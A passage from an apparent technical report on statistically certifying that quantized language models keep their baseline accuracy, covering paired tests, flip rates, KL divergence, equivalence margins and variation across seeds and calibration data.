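The table omits the 4-bit 70B build, whose result a serving bug probably distorted. It also omits three builds in a variant of FP8, none of which had a significant loss.

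Both 4-bit builds in the table clearly lost accuracy, but the loss varied by task. The 8B model lost about 4 points each on mathematics and instruction following, but less than half a point on the reasoning puzzles.

Rounding weights and activations to 8-bit integers had no measurable effect on the 8B model's accuracy but lowered the 70B model's by 0.61 points. A certifier therefore can't assume that a method that is safe for a small model is also safe for a large one. Detecting the 70B model's loss required pairing its scores before and after quantization. Treating them as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.49 points instead of 0.14.

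The evidence for the 0.29-point loss is weaker than the researchers suggest. The three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and the researchers had tested 12 quantized builds. Even if none of the 12 had lost any accuracy, the chance of at least one pooled p-value as low as 0.025 would be roughly one in four.

The 8B build with 8-bit weights also counts as degraded under the researchers' own rule, although they don't discuss it. Its max drop and Fisher p-values were both about 0.013, mainly because of the science benchmark, where 17 of 21 flips were losses. The pooled test detected no degradation. A certifier that could choose among these tests after seeing the results could reach either verdict, so it should commit to a rule beforehand.

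For benchmarks that give partial credit, the researchers replace the coin tosses with a permutation test. The tester takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item, reverses the sign of a random selection of these differences, and recalculates the average. Repeating this many times shows how large an average loss could arise by chance. They found no significant loss when they used this test on gpt-oss-20b with an 8-bit cache. The measured drop was 0.16 points, smaller than the 0.47-point difference between two runs of the unchanged model.

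### How small a loss a test can detect

Before running a benchmark, a certifier can work out whether it has enough items. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for this purpose:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(flip rate / number of items)

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that the test would probably find. The 1.96 comes from allowing a 5% false alarm rate in a test for changes in either direction, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detection. With 100 items and a 10% flip rate, the result is 2.8 × √0.001, or 8.9 points. The formula gives these values for other cases:

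| Items | Detectable change at a 5% flip rate | Detectable change at a 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 25,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many items. A one-sided test can detect slightly smaller losses because its critical value is 1.64 instead of 1.96. With 1,000 items and a 10% flip rate, it would still miss a true loss of 2 points about a third of the time.

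The certifier has to estimate the flip rate in advance, and if the estimate is too low, the test looks more sensitive than it is. Zhuang and colleagues assumed 10% without measuring it. That is a little low for 4-bit weights, judging by the rates of 10.64% and 12.63% that Kübler and colleagues found.

The pilot study by Zhuang and colleagues shows why testers should keep the per-item outputs. They compared four older models with their 4-bit versions on four benchmarks, using 500 items for each comparison. The largest change was a 3.2-point drop, which would be detectable at a 5% flip rate, where the minimum detectable change is 2.8 points, but not at a 10% rate, where it is 4.0 points. Because the researchers had kept only the totals, they could not measure the flip rate or run a paired test, so they could not tell whether the drop was real.

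Changing the prompt's layout also shifted scores on one benchmark by 2 to 10 points. These sizes are rough because each layout was tested on only 50 items, but a tester still needs to use the same layout for the original and quantized models.

Large benchmarks take a lot of compute to run, and many of their items never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the unquantized 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers. They dropped the items it always got right or always got wrong, which removed almost half the benchmark. The remaining items contained 86% of the flips from 4-bit weights and 89% of those from the 8-bit cache.

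This shortcut is useful for comparing many candidate builds but risky for certification. The discarded items include questions that the baseline always answers correctly, and losses on those questions may matter most to users. The full benchmark is therefore safer for the final test.

### The dispute over flips

A quantized model can get 1,000 questions wrong that the original got right, and 1,000 right that the original got wrong, and still have the same accuracy. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that an accuracy test therefore misses a real difference between the models. They tested six quantization methods on Llama 2 and Yi models. Accuracy on seven benchmarks generally moved by no more than 2 points, while as many as 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would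 have raised the flip rates on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40%.

Gains nearly balance losses, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. The gap was smaller on average for wrong answers, so rounding errors changed them more easily. Quantizing Llama-2 70B to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, it has at least a one in three chance of becoming correct, so many of these changes are gains.

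"Accuracy Is Not All You Need" argues that flips, answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse after quantization, are a warning of worse performance in open-ended writing. On 80 two-part conversation tasks, GPT-4 gave the 16-bit Llama-2 70B an average score of 7.43 out of 10 and the six quantized versions between 6.80 and 7.23. In one task, the 4-bit version was asked to list only books published after 1980 but included some from 1954.

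This evidence is suggestive but weak. Two quantized versions of the 13B model scored about 0.3 points higher than their baseline, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's scoring. Noise of that size could account for much of the 70B model's apparent loss, especially as all six comparisons use the same baseline score. The researchers chose the written examples themselves and acknowledge that they interpreted them subjectively. They describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed.

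Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur without quantization. In their reruns of the 8B baseline, up to 2.8% of items flipped. They also object to treating a change of up to 2 points as negligible, since a paired test with enough items can detect much smaller losses.

The results show that a fixed limit on flips can mislead. The FP8 build of Llama-3.1 8B and the version with an 8-bit cache had similar flip rates, but only the cache version lost accuracy. A 5% limit would reject both, yet accept the 70B build with 8-bit integer weights and activations, which flipped only 4.18% of items but lost 0.61 points.

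These are good reasons not to use the flip rate to measure lost accuracy, but they don't address the concern about changed behaviour. The FP8 build flipped at least three times as many items as any of the unquantized reruns, so quantization had changed the model's answers well beyond ordinary variation. A company that has checked a model's answers to particular questions would want to know this even if the average score is the same.

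The right measure depends on what the certificate claims. To certify that accuracy has not fallen, the certifier should compare losses with gains. If the certificate claims that the build behaves like its baseline, the certifier should also report the flip rate, alongside the flip rate for reruns of the unchanged baseline.

### KL divergence as a screening measure

Flips depend on right and wrong answers, so a tester needs a benchmark to count them. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much quantization has changed a model's next-token probabilities, and it can be computed on any text. The tester runs the same text through both models. At each position, the tester computes the following quantity for every possible next token and adds up the results:

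baseline probability × ln(baseline probability / quantized probability)

In the earlier example, where two tokens went from 60% and 40% to 50% each, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8), or about 0.02. Identical probabilities give zero. The tester then averages the divergence over all positions in the text. This takes much less computing than running a full set of benchmarks, so it appeals to people choosing among dozens of builds of one model.

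In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) examined how well a quantized model's divergence from the original predicts its benchmark results. They compared 28 builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on tasks such as programming, mathematics and tool calling. Builds with higher divergence tended to have lower average scores. The rank correlation was -0.72 across all the Qwen builds and -0.86 across all the Devstral builds, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

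Most of this pattern came from builds with obvious damage. Among the 17 Qwen builds closest to the baseline, the correlation was 0.00, and among the 16 closest Devstral builds it was a statistically insignificant -0.24. In these groups, divergence still correlated with the number of results that flipped (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral), but it did not reliably indicate whether the flips were gains or losses.

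In the same study, when one build solved a programming task and another failed it, the build with the lower divergence on that task was the successful one only 42 to 49% of the time, no better than guessing. One likely reason is that a program can be written correctly in many ways, so wording that differs from the baseline's need not be a mistake.

With only 16 or 17 builds in each group, the study can't rule out a modest relationship. The researchers also set the boundary of each group at a point where the correlation was no longer significant, so the result is partly a product of how they chose the groups. They got similar figures when they selected builds that kept at least 99% of the baseline's score, but any narrow selection tends to weaken a correlation. They work for ByteShape, which made at least one of the builds in the study, so they have an interest in how people rank quantized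 models.

A divergence figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which model and text it was measured on. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the model's top token changed was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only about halved the number of changes.

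The constant of proportionality varied from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, so a divergence of 0.01 could mean that 1.3% of token choices had changed, or 5.7%. When Felicio compared copies of the same model on the same text, the copy with the lower divergence almost always had fewer changed choices. Across different models and texts, ranking by divergence was wrong in about 11% of pairs. A certifier that sets a limit on divergence should therefore specify the text and compare only copies of the same model.

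Even the number of changed token choices is a poor measure of how much accuracy a model has lost. Felicio made two compressed versions of Gemma-3-4B, each with a different method of setting some weights to zero, and matched them so that both had a divergence of 0.10 and nearly the same share of changed choices. On school mathematics problems, one version's accuracy fell by 33.3 points and the other's rose by 4.8.

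Helcig and colleagues are more optimistic about using divergence to predict accuracy. Across seven models, they found that average accuracy fell roughly linearly as divergence rose, provided the loss was small. They use this relationship to choose the number of bits. For example, if a 4-bit version has a divergence of 0.05 and keeps 97.5% of the baseline's accuracy, a linear relationship implies that keeping 99% requires a divergence of 0.02 or less. They then search for the smallest version that meets that limit.

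The two findings are compatible if divergence predicts the average effect of adding or removing bits but is too crude to distinguish between builds that are all close to the baseline. Helcig and colleagues also ran benchmarks on the builds their search produced. A certifier could likewise use divergence to rule out badly damaged builds with little computation, then run the full paired test only on the rest.

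## Showing that the difference lies within a stated margin

A small test can miss a real loss. If a certifier accepted "no significant loss" as proof of equivalence, a company could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer items.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the company. The tester starts by assuming that the two models' accuracy differs by at least a stated margin, and calls them equivalent only if the data contradict that assumption. The tester has to choose a margin because no amount of data can show that the difference is exactly zero. The method comes from drug research, where scientists sometimes want to show that a new, cheaper drug works as well as an existing one (Lakens, *Equivalence Tests*, 2017).

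### Two one-sided tests

The usual procedure is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". With a margin of 2 points, it works like this:

1. Before the evaluation, the tester states the margin.
2. The tester runs both models on the same items and calculates the net loss and its standard error.
3. One test checks whether the data rule out a loss of 2 points or more.
4. Another checks whether they rule out a gain of 2 points or more.
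5. The tester declares equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05.

The tester can get the same answer more quickly by calculating a 90% interval, which is the net loss plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, and checking whether all of it lies between -2 and 2. The interval is 90% rather than the more familiar 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

Suppose a quantized model has 52 losses and 48 gains on 1,000 items, which is a net loss of 0.4 points with a standard error of 1 point. A McNemar test finds no significant loss (p = 0.38), but the 90% interval for the net loss runs from -1.24 to 2.04 points, slightly beyond the 2-point margin. The tester can rule out a 2-point gain (p = 0.008) but not quite a 2-point loss (p = 0.055). The tester can't claim either that accuracy has fallen or that it has stayed within the margin, and needs more items.

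Checking for a loss and checking for equivalence can therefore give four combinations of results:

| Items | Losses | Gains | Net loss (points) | 90% interval | Loss detected? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0.0 | -1.6 to 1.6 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 52 | 48 | 0.4 | -1.24 to 2.04 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 550 | 450 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

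In the last row, the loss is real but smaller than the margin. For example, Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Mistral Small that clearly lost accuracy, but the interval for its loss runs from about 0.5 to 1.2 points. A certifier could truthfully say that this build is within 2 points of its baseline, but not that it has lost nothing.

A certifier that cares only about losses can use a non-inferiority test, which drops the test for gains and uses only the upper end of the interval. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compared Q4_K_M versions of a family of coding models with higher-precision versions on 542 programming tasks, using a margin of 3 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the interval ran from 3.1 points better than the 16-bit version to 0.6 points worse. The Q4_K_M version was therefore non-inferior but not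 equivalent. A certifier could state that its accuracy had not fallen by more than 3 points, but not that it was within 3 points of the 16-bit version's.

### How many items the test needs

Singh gives a formula for planning an equivalence test:

items needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / margin²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error allowed in each test, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of passing required when the models are equally accurate. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the typical flip rate in Singh's data is 14%. For a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.14 / 0.02², or 2,164 items. A 1-point margin takes four times as many, 8,656, because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

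These item counts are too low for a test in both directions. With 2,164 items, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance of passing both is only about 60%. Lakens corrects for this by using a larger second number, 1.282 for 80% power. Each test then has a 90% chance of passing, and the chance of passing both is 80%. For MMLU, this raises the requirement to 2,998 items. Singh's figure is right for a non-inferiority test, which has only one direction.

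The correction adds about 39% to every figure in Singh's table. Some of its rows, with the corrected numbers rounded to the nearest ten, are:

| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Singh's figure, 2-point margin | Singh's figure, 1-point margin | Corrected figure, 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 2,076 | 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 2,993 | 1,040 |
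| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 4,735 | 1,640 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 8,656 | 3,000 |
| All benchmarks | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,420 | 2,570 |

Some benchmarks are too small for a strict margin. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 test questions. At a flip rate of 7.7%, the interval would extend 1.26 points either side of the measured difference, so a build could match its baseline's score exactly and still not be shown to lie within a 1-point margin.

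Only flips, where one model gets an item right and the other gets it wrong, add noise to the difference between the models' scores. The difficulty of a benchmark therefore does not directly affect how many items it needs. A very hard test on which both models fail the same questions can need fewer items than an easier one on which they fail different questions. For the models in Singh's data, GPQA is harder than MMLU (median baseline accuracy was 37.3%, against 49.2%) but needs about a third as many items.

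That comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two benchmarks. Judging by the counts in Singh's tables, all his MMLU results come from volunteers' conversions of 2023-era models, and all his GPQA results come from newer builds by Red Hat. The Red Hat builds have far fewer flips overall, so a single build might have more similar flip rates on the two tests. A certifier would be safer measuring its own build's flip rate in a pilot run than taking one from the table. When caution matters, Singh suggests planning for the 75th percentile of the observed flip rates, which raises his figure for GSM8K from 1,184 to 3,068.

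The formula also assumes that quantization has caused no loss. If there is a real loss, the test has to distinguish it from the margin, so the formula must use the margin minus the loss. With a 2-point margin and a 14% flip rate, a true loss of 0.5 points raises the requirement to about 3,850 items, a loss of 1 point to 8,656, and a loss of 1.5 points to about 34,600, which is more than twice the number of questions in MMLU. The adjustment matters for 4-bit builds, since two of those that Kübler and colleagues tested lost 0.87 and 1.73 points.

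Requiring a build to pass several benchmarks makes certification harder still. If a build is as accurate as its baseline and has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent benchmarks, it has only a 26% chance of passing all six. A certifier that wants a separate guarantee for each benchmark should use more items in each, or it will reject many sound builds.

### Public results and published claims

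To find typical flip rates, Singh collected published per-item results for compressed models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters and their baselines. This gave 1,707 comparisons, each of one pair of models on one task. The median flip rate was 12.0% and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, so the share of answers that flipped was typically about five times the net change.

In 145 comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as its baseline, but 128 of these still contained flips. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed at 42.9% although a third of the results had changed. Singh acknowledges that such exact cancellation is more likely to happen by chance on a small test.

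The comparisons come from the archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which people submitted their own conversions, and from Red Hat's published results for its quantized versions of Llama 3.1.

| | Leaderboard archive | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
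| Difference detected | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a few comparisons showed both a real difference and equivalence. In most cases the data could establish neither, partly because many of the tasks are small. The leaderboard archive splits MMLU into 57 subjects, and with 198 questions and a 12% flip rate, the interval would extend 4 points either side. A full run of MMLU would be much more informative. The figures describe the published evidence, and Singh warns against treating them as an estimate of how quantization usually behaves.

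Singh audited 16 equivalence claims from research papers, model download pages and companies' documentation, and found that none had a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave numbers, but these were results measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

Ten of the 16 claims nevertheless rested on enough items for a 2-point margin, and they would still have enough under Lakens's stricter formula. Five others could not be assessed, usually because the source left out the number of items or the baseline score. The remaining claim, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, rested on 1,838 items, fewer than the estimated 2,010 it needed. Singh estimated the flip rates from his survey because no source reported one, and with a slightly lower rate, 1,838 items would have been enough.

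More seriously, outsiders can't check the claims. None of the 16 sources released per-item outputs for the tasks its claim covered, although three released them for other tasks. Such files would be only a few megabytes. Singh does not say that any of the claims is false, and some are probably true.

He proposes that anyone who claims a compressed model is equivalent to its original should:

1. state a margin
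2. run a paired equivalence test at that margin
3. report the flip rate next to the net change
4. compare the number of items tested with the number required
5. release the per-item outputs

The list should include the flip rate because a build can pass an equivalence test even if many results have flipped, as long as the losses and gains nearly cancel.

The sample-size table applies only to benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For graded scores, such as a judge model's rating from 1 to 10, the tester would have to measure how much the difference in score varies from item to item and state the margin in the units of that scale. The full table's rows for MMLU-Pro and the instruction-following test IFEval rest on only five and eight comparisons, respectively. Even when the tester runs the required number of items, the build must still pass the test to be certified.

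### Cloudflare's 4-bit version of GLM-5.2

Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* shows how hard it is to judge equivalence from an ordinary table of scores. Cloudflare, which runs open models for customers, compressed the weights of GLM-5.2 from FP8 to 4-bit integers and described the two versions as indistinguishable. Accuracy fell from 94.39% to 93.56% on GSM8K and from 86.60% to 86.54% on MMLU. Cloudflare reports that every score stayed within 0.8 points of the FP8 version's, but this figure describes the results and was not a margin set beforehand. Cloudflare does not give flip rates or the number of items.

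A reader can estimate the intervals by assuming that Cloudflare ran both benchmarks in full and that the flip rates matched those in Singh's survey. On MMLU, with 14,042 questions and a 14% flip rate, the interval for the loss runs from about -0.5 to 0.6 points, well within a 2-point margin. On GSM8K, with 1,319 questions and a 7.7% flip rate, it runs from about -0.4 to 2.1 points, so its upper end is slightly above the margin.

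The GSM8K verdict depends on the borrowed flip rate. Any rate below about 6.7% would bring the interval inside the margin, and the true rate may well be lower. The FP8 model got only 5.6% of the questions wrong, so a 7.7% flip rate would mean that the 4-bit version corrected more than half of those mistakes and made even more new ones. At a 4% flip rate, the interval would run from -0.1 to 1.7. Cloudflare could settle this by publishing the number of losses and gains.

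In the same article, Cloudflare says that 8-bit and 16-bit caches are indistinguishable for Kimi K2.6, although the MMLU-Pro score fell from 80.29% to 79.29%. If the company ran all of the benchmark's roughly 12,000 questions, the flip rate would have to be above 30% for chance to plausibly explain the drop. Kübler and colleagues found a rate of 9% when they used an 8-bit cache with a different model. At that rate, the interval for the drop would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the build would be equivalent within a 2-point margin even though its accuracy had fallen.

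A certificate should name the baseline next to the margin, because losses can add up across comparisons. Cloudflare compared its 4-bit GLM-5.2 with an 8-bit (FP8) version, not a 16-bit one. If a 4-bit build is within 2 points of an 8-bit build, and the 8-bit build is within 2 points of the 16-bit original, the total loss could be almost 4 points.

### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin is better left to the people whom extra mistakes would harm, or to a certifier acting for them. The company that quantized the model should not choose it alone, because a wider margin makes the model more likely to pass and cheaper to evaluate. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* similarly advises researchers to base the margin on what matters in their own field.

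The margin is easier to judge as a change in the error rate. For a model that gets 94.4% of questions right, a 2-point loss would raise the error rate from 5.6% to 7.6%, an increase of more than a third. For a model that gets half the questions right, the same loss would raise the error rate from 50% to 52%. A hospital and a company that drafts advertisements could reasonably disagree about whether either increase is acceptable.

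Researchers have justified their margins in several ways, not all of which would suit a certificate. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree with one another by more than that. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points. The equivalent for a quantized model would be the variation between repeated runs of its baseline. This is a sensible lower limit for the margin, since a user could hardly object to a difference no larger than that between two runs of the same model, but it does not show how much more the user would tolerate.

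*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points because its difficulty levels have the same tolerance. Four models had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages, but their results still counted as equivalent. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for checking that two sets of puzzles are about equally hard, but it would be very lax for quantization. All the losses that Kübler and colleagues measured were several times smaller than that, apart from one they attributed to a probable serving bug.

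*The Organization of Inference* (2026) also uses a 10-point margin, in an experiment with 40 tasks. An internal protocol recorded the margin, but the archived materials contain no reason for it based on costs or statistical power. Recording a margin in advance prevents the tester from adjusting it to fit the results, but the margin can still be poorly chosen.

Patodiya acknowledges choosing the 3-point margin for the coding models after seeing the data. The choice has a practical basis, since the margin is smaller than the gain of at least 5.2 points that users would get by moving from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one at the same quantization level. The verdicts stay the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, but that range is too narrow to help a customer who wants a margin of 2. A certifier should not accept a margin chosen after seeing the data.

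When there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the researcher has the resources to detect. This makes sense for a psychologist with a limited number of volunteers. In certification, it would give the widest margin to the company that ran the smallest test. A certifier should set the margin first and work out the number of test items from it.

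A quantized model can meet even a strict margin for average accuracy and still have rare, severe failures. Suppose a test has 10,000 medical questions, 20 of them about dangerous drug combinations. If the baseline answered all 20 correctly and the quantized model got them all wrong, those errors would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and gains on easier questions could offset the drop.

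A tighter overall margin would not solve this, because the average gives every mistake the same weight. The certifier would have to test the dangerous questions separately, with their own limit. That takes more such questions than a general benchmark usually contains. With 200 questions on drug combinations and a 5% flip rate, the interval would extend 2.6 percentage points on either side of the measured difference.

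## Repeating runs with different random seeds

The tests described so far run each model once on each question. If a tester runs the same file again, some answers will change, and the score may change too. Repeated runs show how much of a measured difference could come from this variation.

A seed fixes a random choice, so a requirement to test with "five seeds" means little until it says which choice the seeds control. Tests of a quantized model have at least three sources of variation:

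| Source of variation | What the tester repeats | What the spread estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Output sampling | Generates new answers from the same file with a new sampling seed | How much one file's score depends on chance |
| Numerical differences | Generates new answers from the same file on other hardware, batch sizes or software | How much one file's score depends on where and how it runs |
| Calibration texts | Quantizes the model again with newly drawn texts and tests the new file | How much files made by the same procedure differ |

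Repeating the sampling or changing the hardware tests one quantized model file. Drawing new calibration texts produces a new file each time, so it tests the quantization procedure with all its settings.

A certificate for one quantized file requires repeated sampling of the model's outputs but not repeated calibration, because everyone who uses the file runs the same weights and testing them already captures the effect of the calibration texts. A certificate for a quantization recipe also covers files that nobody has made yet. If the recipe uses calibration data, as GPTQ and AWQ do, the certifier has to make several files with different calibration texts and test each one.

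Some researchers instead use seeds to vary the test items. In Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's fact-updating experiment, the models always chose the highest-scoring token, and five seeds determined which names and values appeared in the test. At the difficulty levels the researchers chose for comparison, the 4-bit versions of all three models lost accuracy with every seed. This is good evidence that the loss did not depend on a particular set of items, but it does not show how much the score would vary with random sampling.

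### Rerunning an unchanged model

Kübler and colleagues ran the 16-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct four more times on their 25,282 items and compared each run with the original one:

| Change from the original run | Flip rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100s | 2.73% | +0.14 |
| Hugging Face's Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.76% | +0.08 |

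Only the top row is an exact repeat. About 330 items flipped in that run, but the gains and losses almost cancelled. Gains and losses cancel less well on small benchmarks. On the A100s, accuracy on the story-reasoning test rose by 0.53 points. Under a rule that allowed no benchmark to fall by more than half a point, a chance drop of that size would have failed an unquantized model.

These differences can arise even at temperature zero, because the order in which a chip adds numbers affects how it rounds them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives a total of 1, because each result rounds back down.

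The hardware need not behave randomly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and getting exactly the same result each time. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes its conclusion that most services give varying answers mainly because changes in load change the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together.

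Thinking Machines wrote software routines whose results do not depend on batch size and used them to run Qwen3-8B deterministically. Such routines would help an outsider reproduce a certifier's results answer by answer, but they would not make a single run more representative. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the deterministic version always picks the same one, while users on an ordinary server might get either.

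### Larger swings in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long answers, so a small numerical difference has more chances to change the result. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 conditions, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The standard deviations of accuracy across the 12 conditions, in percentage points, were:

| Model | AIME'24 (30 competition problems) | MATH500 |
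|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 |

All these runs used bfloat16. The 9.15-point figure is partly due to the benchmark's small size, since each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Even so, one run is nearly useless for measuring quantization loss on this test. If a quantized version's scores varied as much as the original's and independently of them, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, even if quantization had no effect.

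More than 90% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's MATH500 answers differed somewhere between conditions, but only 2.2% did when Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit arithmetic. They therefore recommend 32-bit arithmetic for single runs at temperature zero. This doubles memory use and running time, but their own method, which stores weights at 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation, uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation.

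A certifier should be careful with this advice, because calculating at 32 bits changes the build, and a certificate has to cover the effect of low-precision arithmetic. It would be better to run the build as users will run it and average several runs, which Yuan and colleagues also recommend when the tester has enough computing power.

Averaging helped considerably in their experiments. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 under six conditions. For the Qwen-based reasoning model, the standard deviation of the average AIME score between conditions was 1.72 points with 16 runs and 0.37 points with 64. These figures are rough because they come from only six conditions. With 64 runs, the standard deviation at 32 bits was larger, at 0.74 points. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so larger ones could vary more or less.

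### New calibration texts, new files

Singh tested whether the choice between GPTQ and AWQ depends on the random draw of calibration texts. For each of five seeds, he drew 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and gave both methods the same passages. He quantized four models this way and tested the 4-bit versions on all 14,042 MMLU questions and on 1,000 GSM8K questions.

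The table shows GPTQ's accuracy minus AWQ's, in percentage points. A positive number means that GPTQ did better.

| Model and benchmark | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Winner changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | -2.9 | -1.4 | +1.2 | -2.8 | -0.3 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | -11.1 | -9.8 | -8.0 | -8.8 | -10.7 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | -0.9 | -9.1 | -2.3 | -1.5 | -1.7 | No |
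| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | +2.1 | +1.5 | -0.5 | +2.3 | +3.5 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.2 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.6 | -2.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | -1.6 | -2.7 | -4.7 | +1.8 | -1.4 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | +2.3 | -1.5 | -0.4 | -3.6 | -3.4 | Yes |

The better method changed with the seed in five of the eight cases. Singh had decided before the experiment that three such cases would be enough to support his hypothesis.

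The two reversals on MMLU are the most convincing. The standard error of each difference is about 0.4 points, so leads of 1.2 and 1.8 points are unlikely to come from the selection of questions. On GSM8K the standard error is about 1.3 to 1.7 points, so some of the reversals might not recur with other questions.

Accuracy also varied between files made by the same method. The best and worst GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B were 6.4 points apart on MMLU, and those of Llama-3.1-8B were 4.0 points apart. With a 2-point margin, one file could pass and another made by the same method could fail.

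Earlier findings differ on how much the choice of calibration data matters. Singh reports that Williams and Aletras (2024) found substantially different results with different calibration sets, while Paglieri and colleagues (2024) found little effect on newer models, even when they replaced ordinary text with random punctuation. Singh points out that both studies examined one method at a time. A method's accuracy can be fairly stable and still vary by more than the small gap between it and a rival.

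This explains the reversals, but not the large ranges that Singh found on MMLU, which fit poorly with the idea that calibration matters little. The 8-billion-parameter model had almost the same range as the 1.5-billion one, so small model size doesn't fully explain the ranges. His experiment covers only 4-bit quantization, two methods and one source of text, so results may vary less with other quantization setups.

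Averaging over five seeds made the comparison more reliable. Singh repeatedly resampled both the seeds and the questions and checked whether the other method then had the better average. This happened less than 5% of the time in six of the eight cases, but 13% and 26% of the time in the other two. He warns that these results do not show that five seeds are enough in general.

Five files from different seeds give only a rough idea of how much a recipe's accuracy varies. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. With 20 files, the range narrows to 0.8 to 1.5 times.

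Predicting the next file's accuracy is also harder than estimating the recipe's average. The MMLU scores of the five GPTQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On the same assumption, a 95% interval for the recipe's average accuracy extends 1.9 points either side of the measured mean, while the interval for one new file extends 4.6 points. A certificate for a recipe should state whether it applies to the recipe's average accuracy or to the accuracy of a single new file.

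A company could also make five files and submit the one that scores highest. This is legitimate if the certificate covers only that file, and users benefit if the file really is better. But the highest score is probably partly luck. If all five files were equally accurate and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be 1.16 points too high on average. The certifier should therefore test the chosen file on questions that weren't used to choose it.

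### More runs or more questions

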